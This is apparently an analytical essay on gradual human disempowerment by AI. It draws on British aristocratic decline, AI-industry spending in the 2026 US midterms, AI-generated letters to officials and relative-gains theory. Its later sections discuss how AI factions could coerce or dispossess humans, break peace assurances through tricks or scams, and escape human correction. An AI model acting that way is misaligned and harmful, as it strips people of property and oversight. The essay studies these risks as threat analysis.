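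One reader asked Barnett whether he was proposing to surrender in advance to whoever took over and, if so, whether the reader could have all of Barnett's possessions. This is unfair to Barnett, who defends only peaceful and lawful change, but the reader was right that people can always make an outcome look good by changing their values to fit it. Descendants of the aristocracy may sincerely approve of democracy, but they also have other reasons to, such as what it did for everybody else. We would need similar reasons to approve of a future in which humans had little influence.

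Others asked Barnett what humans could offer AI systems in trade. He answered that people would still own land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as pensioners do, protected by law. Millidge's problem still applies, because if AI systems manage capital better than humans do, they could legally end up owning nearly all of it, leaving humans with less and less to trade.

### Losing power to people much like themselves

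British landowners had advantages that humans might lack in a world of powerful AI systems. They could marry into new wealth, as the ninth Duke of Marlborough did when he married the American heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt, whose money helped to save his indebted estate. Many of the newly rich also wanted to join the landowning class. The Wills family, for example, made millions from tobacco and bought country houses and estates across Somerset and Gloucestershire. Nairn goes further, arguing that the British middle class accepted the landowners' political and cultural leadership as a condition of its own existence.

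Marriage and new titles also blurred the line between the groups, so the peerage could stay rich partly by admitting richer people. The original families' share of wealth may therefore have fallen further than the average for all peers suggests. Humans might do something similar if they could merge with AI systems, which both Millidge and Barnett hope will become possible, though unlike marriage, this would require new technology.

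The people who took over from the landowners also shared many of their needs. Voters who taxed a duke wanted clean water and a country safe from invasion, and he benefited from both. They taxed him under laws that also applied to other rich people, and the average peer remained among the richest 1%. AI systems might have no use for clean water or anything else that keeps humans alive.

In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land long after they have stopped contributing to the economy. Others start to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings who seem to deserve them more. British land reformers also complained about idle owners, but they wanted the land for people. A landowner who lost his estate could still live in the society the reformers built, while Duvenaud's family might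 have nowhere else to go.

Landowners in some other countries fared much worse. Russian landowners, for example, lost their estates without compensation after the 1917 revolution. Some of Millidge's readers pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, while others replied that people notice the families who survived and forget the rest. The British probate records partly address this objection, because they include peers who did badly as well as the famous dukes. But Britain is one of the more fortunate cases, so its landowners are better evidence that a gentle decline is possible than that it is likely.

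### The new industrialists

Duvenaud says that British aristocrats saw a giant new source of wealth appear but mostly failed to share in it, and that, as far as he understands, they ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms". He is too pessimistic about the period before 1914, when many landowners gained, and he understates the losses of the mid-twentieth century, when peers' average wealth fell by about three-quarters. By 2018 that average had recovered in real terms. He adds that British kings once had absolute power and now have very little room to act, which shows that someone can keep a grand position after losing its power.

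But today's AI owners resemble the industrialists, because they own the new source of wealth. People whose wealth is in houses and older companies are most like the landowners who missed it, and they would have to buy into AI to keep up. Most people own too little to resemble either group, and in this respect they are closer to the landless majority of 1873. Millidge and Barnett leave out these differences when they compare all of humanity to an aristocracy.

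AI owners might also capture more of the gains than the landowners or even the industrialists did. One reader of Millidge's essay argued that if developers could make AI systems reliably serve their owners without making the systems less competitive, owners would no longer know less than their managers. It would be as if aristocrats who held half of the capital also had half of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. An AI system that wanted nothing for itself would pass all the gains to its owner, including the part that human managers and workers would otherwise take by pursuing their own careers and higher wages.

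This would stop value from going to AI systems, but it wouldn't necessarily keep it with the original owners. If several companies sold similar AI services, they would have to compete on price, and customers would get much of the benefit, just as industrialists benefited when landlords competed for tenants. An owner with no strong rivals could keep more. An AI system that served its owner perfectly would also do nothing for people who didn't own one, so the technology could protect humanity's total wealth while leaving most people with a smaller share of it.

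The industrialists also depended on workers, who could strike, and both industrialists and landowners eventually had to pay taxes that a mass electorate wanted. AI owners may need far fewer workers, which would leave taxation as the main way for everyone else to claim part of the gains. Taxation works only while voters can still make a government impose it.

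## Voters with better tools and AI companies with more money

In an election with a million voters, the head of an AI company casts a millionth of the votes, like every other voter, however rich they become. AI owners therefore gain political influence from their wealth only if money can change who stands for office, how other people vote or what officials do after they win.

The United States midterm elections of November 2026 are a good test because people in the AI industry paid for advertisements in dozens of congressional races. Some wanted looser regulation of AI and others stricter, so they were partly spending against each other.

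### Where the money came from

Most of the industry's organised spending went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. They cannot legally give money to candidates or coordinate with them, so they mostly buy advertising. Two networks of these committees dominated, each with one arm for supporting Democrats and another for supporting Republicans.

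| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light national framework that overrides state AI laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Anthropic (at least $20 million) |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

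The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before officials had settled two of Leading the Future's races. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta also started its own committee, partly to resist regulation by the states.

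Public First counted its own spending, and official records support smaller figures for both networks. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, lists $37.3 million in spending by Leading the Future for or against particular candidates. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $18.5 million for Public First's Democratic arm, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* lists $7.9 million for its Republican arm. The rest may have gone to general advertising, staff and gifts to other groups.

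Leading the Future told NOTUS, a political news outlet, that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the lead committee's FEC filing for mid-August to December reported receipts of $50.3 million. Part of the gap was probably pledges, since Andreessen and Horowitz each paid half of their $25 million the following February. Some of the money may also have gone to the network's nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors.

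Public First has a nonprofit too. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. Such a condition has a limited effect if the donation frees other donors' money for campaigning.

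Even by the larger totals, the two networks spent about $117 million, or 1% of the $11.9 billion that the research group OpenSecrets expected to be spent on the midterms, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk leads US midterm election donations with nearly $500 million*. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million alone.

But AI owners also gave large sums outside these networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the total for Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million and for the Brockmans at $50 million. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company among other businesses, gave more than $445 million, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. These five people together gave about $611 million, or 5% of the expected total. Musk has many reasons to give to politicians, so how much of this counts as AI money is a matter of judgement.

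### AI money on both sides

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. AI committees, including smaller groups, spent more than $27 million on the race, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39% with most of the votes counted.

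So the side with less AI money got the result it wanted, but it is hard to tell whether its money was the reason. The retiring representative and the state's governor also supported Lasher, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million on his behalf. The attacks may have helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was nowhere near the front of the field when Leading the Future made him its first target.

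Leading the Future didn't gain an ally in Congress either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he promised to take no instructions from either side's AI companies. The network may have cared more about warning other politicians. Fairshake had earlier spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown for this purpose, and Brown lost his seat. Nobody has measured whether legislators now avoid sponsoring AI bills for fear of the same treatment, but if they do, the money has bought influence that election results don't show.

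The victory also lost the network some support. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to what had happened to Bores, and the network's only named Democratic donor later distanced himself from it. Employees can evidently still restrain AI owners, at least while the owners need them.

When AI donors oppose each other, much of their spending may cancel out, as in other positional contests, so it is misleading to treat AI owners as one party with a single share of influence. But the donors chose which of several hundred congressional races to turn into a national argument about AI. A voter in Manhattan could choose between the candidates but had no comparable power over the subject of the advertisements.

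### What the candidates' results show

Leading the Future's record of 41 wins from 48 is weak evidence that its money changed results, because it may have backed candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose that 40 of its candidates had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had an even chance. They could have expected 42 wins without any of its spending. These odds are invented, but the network did favour safe seats in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to general-election races that either party might win.

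A lopsided result can mislead in the same way. In the Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026), a Montana Republican blames his 30-point primary defeat on $877,000 of advertisements for his opponent. But the committee that paid for the ads may have backed the candidate who was already likely to win.

The AI industry's largest bet on a competitive general-election race failed. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", although Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Her defeat is weak evidence that money has no effect, because voters across the country were angry with Republicans about rising prices and a war in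 Iran, and she might have lost by more without the advertisements.

Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which voters to reach. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They did find effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Most of the experiments tested visits, calls and letters, so they are less reliable evidence about the effects of millions of dollars of television advertising.

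Leading the Future seems to have reasoned similarly. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, it spent $27.4 million on primaries, where it thought money could do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI policy. A primary in a safe seat effectively decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it.

### From winning an election to changing a law

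AI-funded advertisements usually avoid the subject of AI policy, as The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* describes, so voters who respond to them may not know that it is at stake. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah, Ben McAdams, for resisting Trump's MAGA movement, and praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". How much the donors gain from such advertisements depends on what the winners do afterwards.

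So far, the winners the network backed have not reliably supported its positions. It spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a Californian Democrat it also supported, has taken a position closer to its own, but he may have held that position without its support.

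Donors may want access to politicians more than promises from them. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists the leaders of both parties in the House among the recipients of direct gifts from AI companies and executives. Republican Mike Johnson received $108,887 and Democrat Hakeem Jeffries received $104,300. Both held safe seats, so the donors were probably not trying to decide who won.

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman tested whether political donations help people get meetings with congressional offices. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 offices for meetings about a bill. Everyone who wanted to attend was a political donor, but the group revealed this to only about a third of the offices, chosen at random. It described the attendees to the other offices as local constituents. Nothing else differed, so any difference in how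 the two sets of offices responded came from describing the attendees as donors.

Of the offices that knew about the donations, 12.5% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others. These percentages correspond to about eight and three offices, so the exact ratio is uncertain. When meetings with other senior staff are included, the offices that knew gave access three to four times as often. The experiment shows that officials give donors more of their time, which is in fixed supply. It can't show whether the meetings changed any official's vote, and it tested ordinary donors rather than people who fund super PACs.

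For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in federal policy from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of people richer than 90% of the population, and the positions of interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. Once they controlled for the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference to whether a change was adopted.

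Other researchers dispute what these findings imply. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the same questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%, a gap that chance alone could easily produce with so few questions. Gilens and Page replied that this method treats small and large disagreements alike, and that the affluent do better when the groups are further apart.

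Both sides could be right, since people on middle incomes may usually get what they want because richer people want it too. If so, their influence would be fragile, because AI might end that agreement. Workers and AI owners may disagree about taxes on capital more than the middle and the affluent disagreed about most policies in the 1980s. But the study doesn't measure the effect of money. Its affluent group began at a household income of about $146,000 in 2012, and people with that income may also get their way because they vote more often or resemble politicians.

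Even policy changes that most affluent people wanted failed more than half the time, which gives an advantage to anyone who prefers no law. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents therefore need only 41 of the 100 senators to block a bill, and the network could keep that many allies even if it lost most of its contested races.

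### Letters that anyone can write

AI also increases what ordinary voters can do. A person can ask a chatbot what a long bill would change, have it draft a letter to a senator, and get help planning a local campaign. For someone who has never written to an official, this is a clear gain in absolute capability. *Data centres to deepfakes*, by Birnbaum and Allison, describes campaigns that are short of money using AI models, but warns that opponents can use the same models to spread disinformation.

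An early experiment suggested that officials would take such letters seriously. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the rest. The legislators answered about 17% of the students' emails and 15% of GPT-3's. The rates were nearly the same for emails about gun control and health.

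At the time, legislators had little reason to suspect that a machine had written to them. Replying also takes an office little effort, and a reply doesn't mean that anyone reconsidered a vote. Still, the result shows that legislators could not reliably tell the letters apart. Kreps and Kriner worried that one person could therefore imitate a large public campaign, and that officials would lose a way of learning what voters care about.

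The amount of AI writing has since grown. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator showed signs of AI help by late 2024. They inferred this from changes in word use across many complaints, so they couldn't tell which ones AI had helped to write. Use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees, which is consistent with AI helping people who find official letters hard to write.

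Organised interests can use the tools as well. In 2025, Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments against rules meant to reduce pollution from gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a consultant had organised the comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy. When the agency contacted a few of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not submitted one. The agency's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. It is unclear how much the campaign mattered, because some of the comments may have been sincere and board members may have had other reasons for their votes.

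If such campaigns become common, each real letter will probably count for less. Suppose an office has time to read 200 letters a week carefully. If 400 arrive, each has an even chance of being read carefully, and if 4,000 arrive, the chance falls to 5%. The office could use AI to summarise all 4,000, but it would still need to know which came from constituents who cared enough to write. Checking identities would remove letters from invented people, but not those from real people who had clicked a button without thinking.

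When AI fills their inboxes with messages, officials can rely more on people they already know, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation when proposals stopped being informative. Congressional staff have long given more weight to a personal message or a visit than to a form letter. A donor who has met the senator therefore doesn't lose influence as the number of messages grows. Voters can still show that they care in ways that are hard to fake, such as visiting an office or bringing 50 neighbours to a public meeting, but this takes the time and effort that AI was supposed to save.

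### Why political liberties depend on other people's means

The American philosopher John Rawls gave a general reason to expect this difficulty. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguished a liberty from its worth, which is how useful the liberty is to the person who has it. Two people may have the same freedom of religion even if only one can afford a pilgrimage. The richer person's pilgrimage doesn't make the poorer person's freedom less useful.

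Rawls's general theory allows some people to be richer if this also benefits the worst off, but he made an exception for political liberties. He required them to have roughly equal worth, so that people with similar talent and motivation have similar chances of influencing policy whatever their wealth. He thought this was necessary because the public political process has limited space. Citizens who want to influence a law or win an office compete over the same decision, so people with much greater means can crowd out those with less. The usefulness of one citizen's right to speak, campaign and stand for office thus depends on what others can spend. He suggested public funding of campaigns and limits on contributions.

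On this view, giving every voter a chatbot can't make up for a widening gap in political spending. The gap is already large. By mid-October 2026, the 40 biggest donors had given $2.4 billion, equal to about a quarter of what all campaigns and committees had spent by then.

But some parts of the political process are more limited than others. A senator has only so many hours, while anyone can publish an argument online. Extra advertising also has less effect once voters have heard from both sides, so a campaign may need only enough money to be heard, even if its rival has more. A voter's wealth doesn't affect how much their vote counts. And while strikes would lose their force if machines could do everybody's work, votes would still decide who governs, provided that those in power accepted the result.

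Voters used that force several times in November 2026. They rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In Texas, Musk spent $205 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Ken Paxton, who lost to the Democrat James Talarico. Talarico relied on a national network of small donors and raised $146.3 million, according to USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?*. Pooling many small donations helped his supporters overcome Musk's larger fortune, so his win shows the value of organisation, though it still took money. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters' opinions on AI more than the industry's spending. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI would do more harm than good.

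The strongest case on the other side comes from California, and it concerns a power that people without capital may come to depend on. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth to fund health care. Opponents, including the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, raised more than $375 million and outspent supporters by 250 to 1. On election night the measure was heading for defeat. Voters may have had their own doubts, such as a fear that billionaires would leave and the state would lose the taxes they pay. But Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can persuade people in votes on ballot measures.

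The billionaires had good reason to spend so much. Someone with $200 billion would have owed $10 billion under a 5% tax, so the entire $375 million would have been less than 4% of that one person's bill. If AI made the same fortune ten times larger, the bill would be $100 billion, and a campaign of the same size would cost less than 0.4% of it, with the same number of voters to persuade.

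## States that grow richer while rivals grow faster

A voter whose opponents far outspend her still lives under a government that counts her vote, but states have no government above them. If one country grows richer while its rival grows faster, the rival may be able to use its lead to take what the slower country has gained. Scholars of international relations have therefore argued about absolute and relative gains for decades. Britain between about 1870 and 1950 is a useful test because it gained so much while falling so far behind.

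### Britain's larger fleet and smaller share

British people became much richer in these years and British factories produced more, but other countries' factories grew faster.

| | 1870–1880 | 1913–1914 | 1950–1953 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British income per person | $3,190 | $4,921 | $6,939 |
| American income per person | $2,445 | $5,301 | $9,561 |
| British manufacturing output (1880 = 1) | 1 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
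| Britain's part of world manufacturing | 23% | 14% | 8% |
| British warships | 650,000 tons | 2.7 million tons | fewer than the United States |

The income figures are the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences. The manufacturing figures come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch's 1982 study of industrialisation. The tonnages come from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987).

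American growth didn't make the average British person poorer. American wheat cut landowners' rents, but it also made bread cheaper for their tenants and for factory workers.

The navy is different, because a fleet's usefulness depends on the fleets it may have to fight. By Kennedy's figures, Britain's share of the warship tonnage of the eight leading powers fell from 42% in 1880 to 33% in 1914, although its own fleet quadrupled. Germany kept its battleships just across the North Sea, so the Royal Navy brought ships home from distant stations. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America, and in 1902 it made an alliance with Japan, partly to protect its position in East Asia. Britain made both concessions before the First World War, so the growth of its rivals is the most likely explanation.

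Other losses came mainly from war and debt. The national debt rose from about 25% of annual national income in 1914 to more than 200% after 1945. During the Second World War, Britain sold over £1 billion of overseas investments to pay for supplies. These losses would have hurt even if no other country had grown. The government did further damage in 1925, when it chose to return to the gold standard at the pre-war exchange rate, which made British exports too expensive.

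The effects of war and relative economic decline are hard to separate completely. Germany's growth enabled it to fight two long wars, and by 1946 only the United States was rich enough to lend Britain what it needed. The Americans lent the money on the condition that foreigners who earned pounds could exchange them for dollars. Britain complied in July 1947 but lost dollars so quickly that it suspended the exchange after five weeks. War had created the need for a loan, but Britain's smaller share of the world economy helps explain why it had to accept the lender's terms.

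Income per person would have been a poor measure of the danger Germany posed to Britain. In 1913 the average German's income was only about three-quarters of the average Briton's, but Germany had more people and slightly more manufacturing.

### Why states fear a partner's larger gain

In the 1980s, liberal institutionalist scholars argued that states mostly care about their own gains and can cooperate if they expect to keep dealing with each other. They often used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to show this. In an example from *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), two players lose 15 each over three rounds if they betray each other every time, but only 3 each if they cooperate.

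Realists, who think states must above all look after their own security, doubted that this was enough. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the American political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that a state may turn down a profitable agreement if its partner would profit more. He wrote a state's view of a deal as

value of a deal = own gain − *k* × (partner's gain − own gain)

Here *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose a trade agreement would bring 10 to country A and 40 to country B. If *k* is 0, A values the agreement at 10 and signs. If *k* is 0.5, A values it at 10 − 0.5 × (40 − 10) = −5 and refuses. Grieco expected *k* to be larger between rivals than between old allies, but never zero, because an ally may later become an enemy.

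His reason was survival rather than envy. Open University's *China and the USA* quotes his description of states as "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities". The course also quotes Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the time, who thought two states might both give up large gains because each feared how the other would use its new strength. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains that a government can spend new wealth from trade on schools and parks or on weapons, so a state facing a very lopsided agreement may prefer no trade at all.

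A second realist fear is that a country could be coerced without being invaded. If one country depends on another for something essential, such as oil, the supplier can get its way by threatening to cut off the supply. Britain was in a similar position in 1946, when it needed dollars.

### The same trade when war is cheap and when it is costly

Grieco's *k* measures how much a state minds a gap but doesn't explain why some gaps are dangerous. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces states' worry about relative gains to the constraints they face. Earlier writers had mostly traced it to preferences, with liberals assuming that states want absolute gains and realists that they want relative gains. Powell assumes that states care only about what they themselves end up with. They may still worry about a partner's gain, depending above all on whether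 the partner could use its advantage to conquer them without heavy losses.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares this to how economists treat firms. They assume a monopolist and a small shop both want profit, and explain the monopolist's higher prices by its lack of competitors.

An example with invented numbers, simpler than Powell's own model, shows how the argument works. Countries A and B each start with 100. The trade agreement would raise A to 110 and B to 140. Either country can then attack, and the winner takes everything the two own. Under the sharper contest rule given earlier, which squares each side's strength, B would win about 62% of the time. Each side also loses a fixed amount by fighting, whoever wins.

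| | War costs each side 5 | War costs each side 20 |
|---|---|---|
| B's wealth if it trades and keeps the peace | 140 | 140 |
| B's expected wealth if it trades and then attacks | 149.6 | 134.6 |
| What B does after trading | attacks | keeps the peace |
| A's expected wealth if it trades | 90.4 | 110 |
| A's wealth if it refuses to trade | 100 | 100 |
| What A does | refuses | trades |

If A refuses, the two stay equal and neither gains by attacking. A refuses the agreement in the first column only because B would use its extra wealth to take A's, not because A minds B being richer.

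A peaceful surrender wouldn't help A much. B expects 149.6 from a cheap war, so it would accept no less in a settlement. The two own 250 between them, which leaves A with at most 100.4, hardly more than it had at the start. So when war is cheap, A loses nearly all of its gain from trade even without fighting.

Dividing the gains differently would help. If B handed 10 of its 40 to A, A would have 120 and B 130. B would then gain slightly less than 5 by attacking, too little to cover the cost of a cheap war. Both countries would still be better off than without trade, although B would have to pay A before it could earn anything. So a state can have good reason to insist on a more equal share even if it doesn't care about equality.

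Powell (1996) argues that the risk of war depends on the gap between what each side has now and what it could expect to get by fighting, so a very unequal division can be stable if it matches the balance of power. Britain's retreat in the Americas fits this account. Britain kept the peace by giving the United States what it might otherwise have fought for, but this meant conceding things Britain had once been able to refuse.

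Staying safe can also be expensive. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and whose arms also affect which of them gets its way in disputes. A state that arms to deter its neighbour has less left to enjoy in peacetime, so it has less to lose from war, and the neighbour needs more arms to deter it in turn. This can happen even if each state knows what the other wants. Britain's fourfold increase in tonnage was partly an expense of this kind, since much of it served to keep a lead Britain already had.

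### More than two countries

When there are only two countries, one country's relative gain is the other's relative loss. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, the political scientist Duncan Snidal (1991) showed that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses to trade falls behind all the states that trade.

Suppose A cares about nothing except its lead over the average of the other countries. The agreement with B still brings 10 to A and 40 to B, and countries outside it gain nothing:

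change in A's lead = 10 − 40 ÷ number of other countries

If B is the only other country, the change is −30 and A refuses. With four other countries, including B, the change is zero. With nine, it is about 5.6, so A signs even though its only aim is to get ahead. B gains more than A, but A pulls ahead of the other eight.

Using a simple average treats every country as equally dangerous to A, but Britain in 1910 had much more reason to fear German growth than Swiss growth. If A gives B half the weight and divides the rest among eight harmless countries, the change becomes 10 − 20 = −10, and A refuses again.

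Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated both models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case rather than answering it, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about a gap. Snidal offered a further proof that didn't rely on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Snidal's result is still most useful where a country has many possible partners and no single enemy.

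*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* goes further than any of them. Following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, it argues that anything worth fighting over can be divided, and that any division gives one side more and the other less. When India and China reaffirmed their border in 1993, India accepted less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed. This is convincing for a border but less so for trade, which can leave both sides with more. The essay is more convincing about repeated games. If one player can destroy the other after the first round, there are no later rounds in which they can benefit from cooperating.

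### Weak people under strong laws

Barnett bases his argument that humans could live safely with much stronger AI systems on the cost of war. In the exchange under Leong's post, Barnett asked what people would expect from genetically engineered humans far cleverer than everyone else, or from human minds running on computers. Most people he asks expect them to trade and compromise. He thinks the economic models of war he cited should apply to AI systems too.

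He also suggested three reasons why war might have become rarer since about 1500: people are richer and have more to lose, they depend more on distant trade, and populations are older. He put little confidence in any one of them. In Powell's terms, the first two raise the cost of war. AI could lower it for a side whose machines did the fighting, because that side would lose equipment rather than lives.

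Powell's reasoning supports Barnett when fighting is expensive. But Barnett also said that the models hold when one side is much stronger, and this is true only of their prediction that the two sides will settle. Suppose A stays at 110, B grows to 1,000, and war still costs each side 5. B would now win about 99% of the time. A could expect about 8 from a war, and B about 1,092 of their combined 1,110, so both would prefer a settlement that left A with between 8 and 18. War would be unlikely, as Barnett said, but the threat of it would still have taken more than four-fifths of A's wealth.

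B can never take more than A owns, however rich B becomes, which gives A some protection. If war cost B a tenth of its wealth, or 100, B would leave A alone. A small party is therefore safe, whatever its share, if attacking it is expensive compared with what it owns, but fighting a much weaker opponent is usually cheap.

In the later discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Barnett made an argument about law rather than war. Any one person is already extremely weak compared with everybody else combined and couldn't stop the rest of the world from robbing them, yet most people don't live in fear of this. He thinks laws could protect humans from AI systems as they now protect individuals from everybody else.

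The comparison shows that a tiny share of power is compatible with a secure life, but that security depends today largely on everybody else not being a single party. A burglar faces police officers and judges who have homes of their own and would be less safe if burglary went unpunished. Barnett made a similar point under Leong's post, saying that a group of people who together own over 99% of the world's wealth could conquer the rest if they united, but they have no common plan. He expects AI systems to be just as divided, and doubts that a war would put all humans on one side and all AI systems on the other.

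Yet a powerful group can keep the law among its own members and break it with outsiders. In 1832, the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Federal troops still drove most of the Cherokee west in 1838, and American citizens went on trusting their own title deeds. Citizens would have lost by breaking the law with each other, but they lost little by breaking it with the Cherokee, who had few votes or soldiers to retaliate with.

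One reader asked Barnett whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect, since humans would write the first laws and AI systems could understand them. But AI systems could understand a law without having a reason to obey it, and Barnett's answer depends on them continuing to have such a reason.

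### When each side misjudges the other

A costly war protects the weaker side only if both sides know roughly who would win. Wei Dai's example, in which an AI faction puts its chance of victory at 99% and the humans put theirs at 50%, shows how much cost it takes to make up for a mistake. The two chances add up to 149%, so the sides together expect to win 49% more than there is. Some division will satisfy both only if

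combined cost of war ≥ (sum of the two believed chances − 1) × value of what they are fighting over

If the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by going to war, the AI faction demands at least 89 and the humans at least 40, which together exceed the prize by 29. If each side would lose 25, the minimum demands fall to 74 and 25, which total 99, so an agreement is barely possible.

Barnett accepted that such a war was plausible, perhaps more than 10% likely, but not that it was the default. He replied that humans already misjudge each other, yet most of them are at peace most of the time. He didn't see why replacing one irrational side with a rational one should make things worse. Dai answered that countries can estimate their chances against each other from a long record of wars, whereas nobody has fought a war against advanced AI. Better information would help with this problem,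 though in the example with B at 1,000, A would also learn how little it could demand.

Dai thought a lack of credible assurances was a more likely cause of war than misjudgement. Even if an AI faction offered peace today, humans couldn't know that it would keep its word once it was even stronger, or that a clever mechanism for guaranteeing the peace wasn't a trick. If they accepted anyway, he expected them to lose their property fairly soon, either all at once or through scams, blackmail and theft. Ukraine faced a similar problem in 1994, when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

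His last reason was that society would have little incentive to protect people who consumed a lot and produced very little. He compared them with landlords after communist takeovers. Workers in that position couldn't threaten to strike, and a country that its neighbours don't need similarly has nothing to withhold from them.

### Protection without a large share

Small countries are the best evidence that weak parties can still be safe. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that conquest often eliminated states before 1945 but hardly ever did afterwards. Most surviving states had a negligible share of world power, and many had neighbours that could have overrun them within days.

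States with a small share of world power have usually relied on stronger states for protection. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months, which Kuwait couldn't have done alone. Its protectors wanted to keep Iraq from controlling more of the world's oil and to deter other governments from conquest. Kuwait's small share of power was enough only because countries with a large share were willing to enforce the rule against conquest.

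An individual who falls behind AI owners might find protectors in the same way, as long as a government that answers to voters stays stronger than the owners. If humans as a whole fall behind AI systems, only other AI systems will be strong enough to enforce the rule. Barnett expects many of them to have a stake in preventing a takeover. That would be enough only if the systems that could punish an attack on humans gained more from punishing it than from joining in, and if this stayed true as humans became weaker. Humans would also need a way to check this before giving up the means to defend themselves, because they couldn't correct a mistake afterwards.

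Shared property law might provide such a reason. If AI systems held wealth through the same courts and registers as humans, each system might worry about losing its own property next if a court let others seize what humans owned. They would worry less if they could write an exception that applied only to humans, so the protection would be stronger if human and AI property were hard to tell apart, for example because humans and AI systems owned shares in the same companies.
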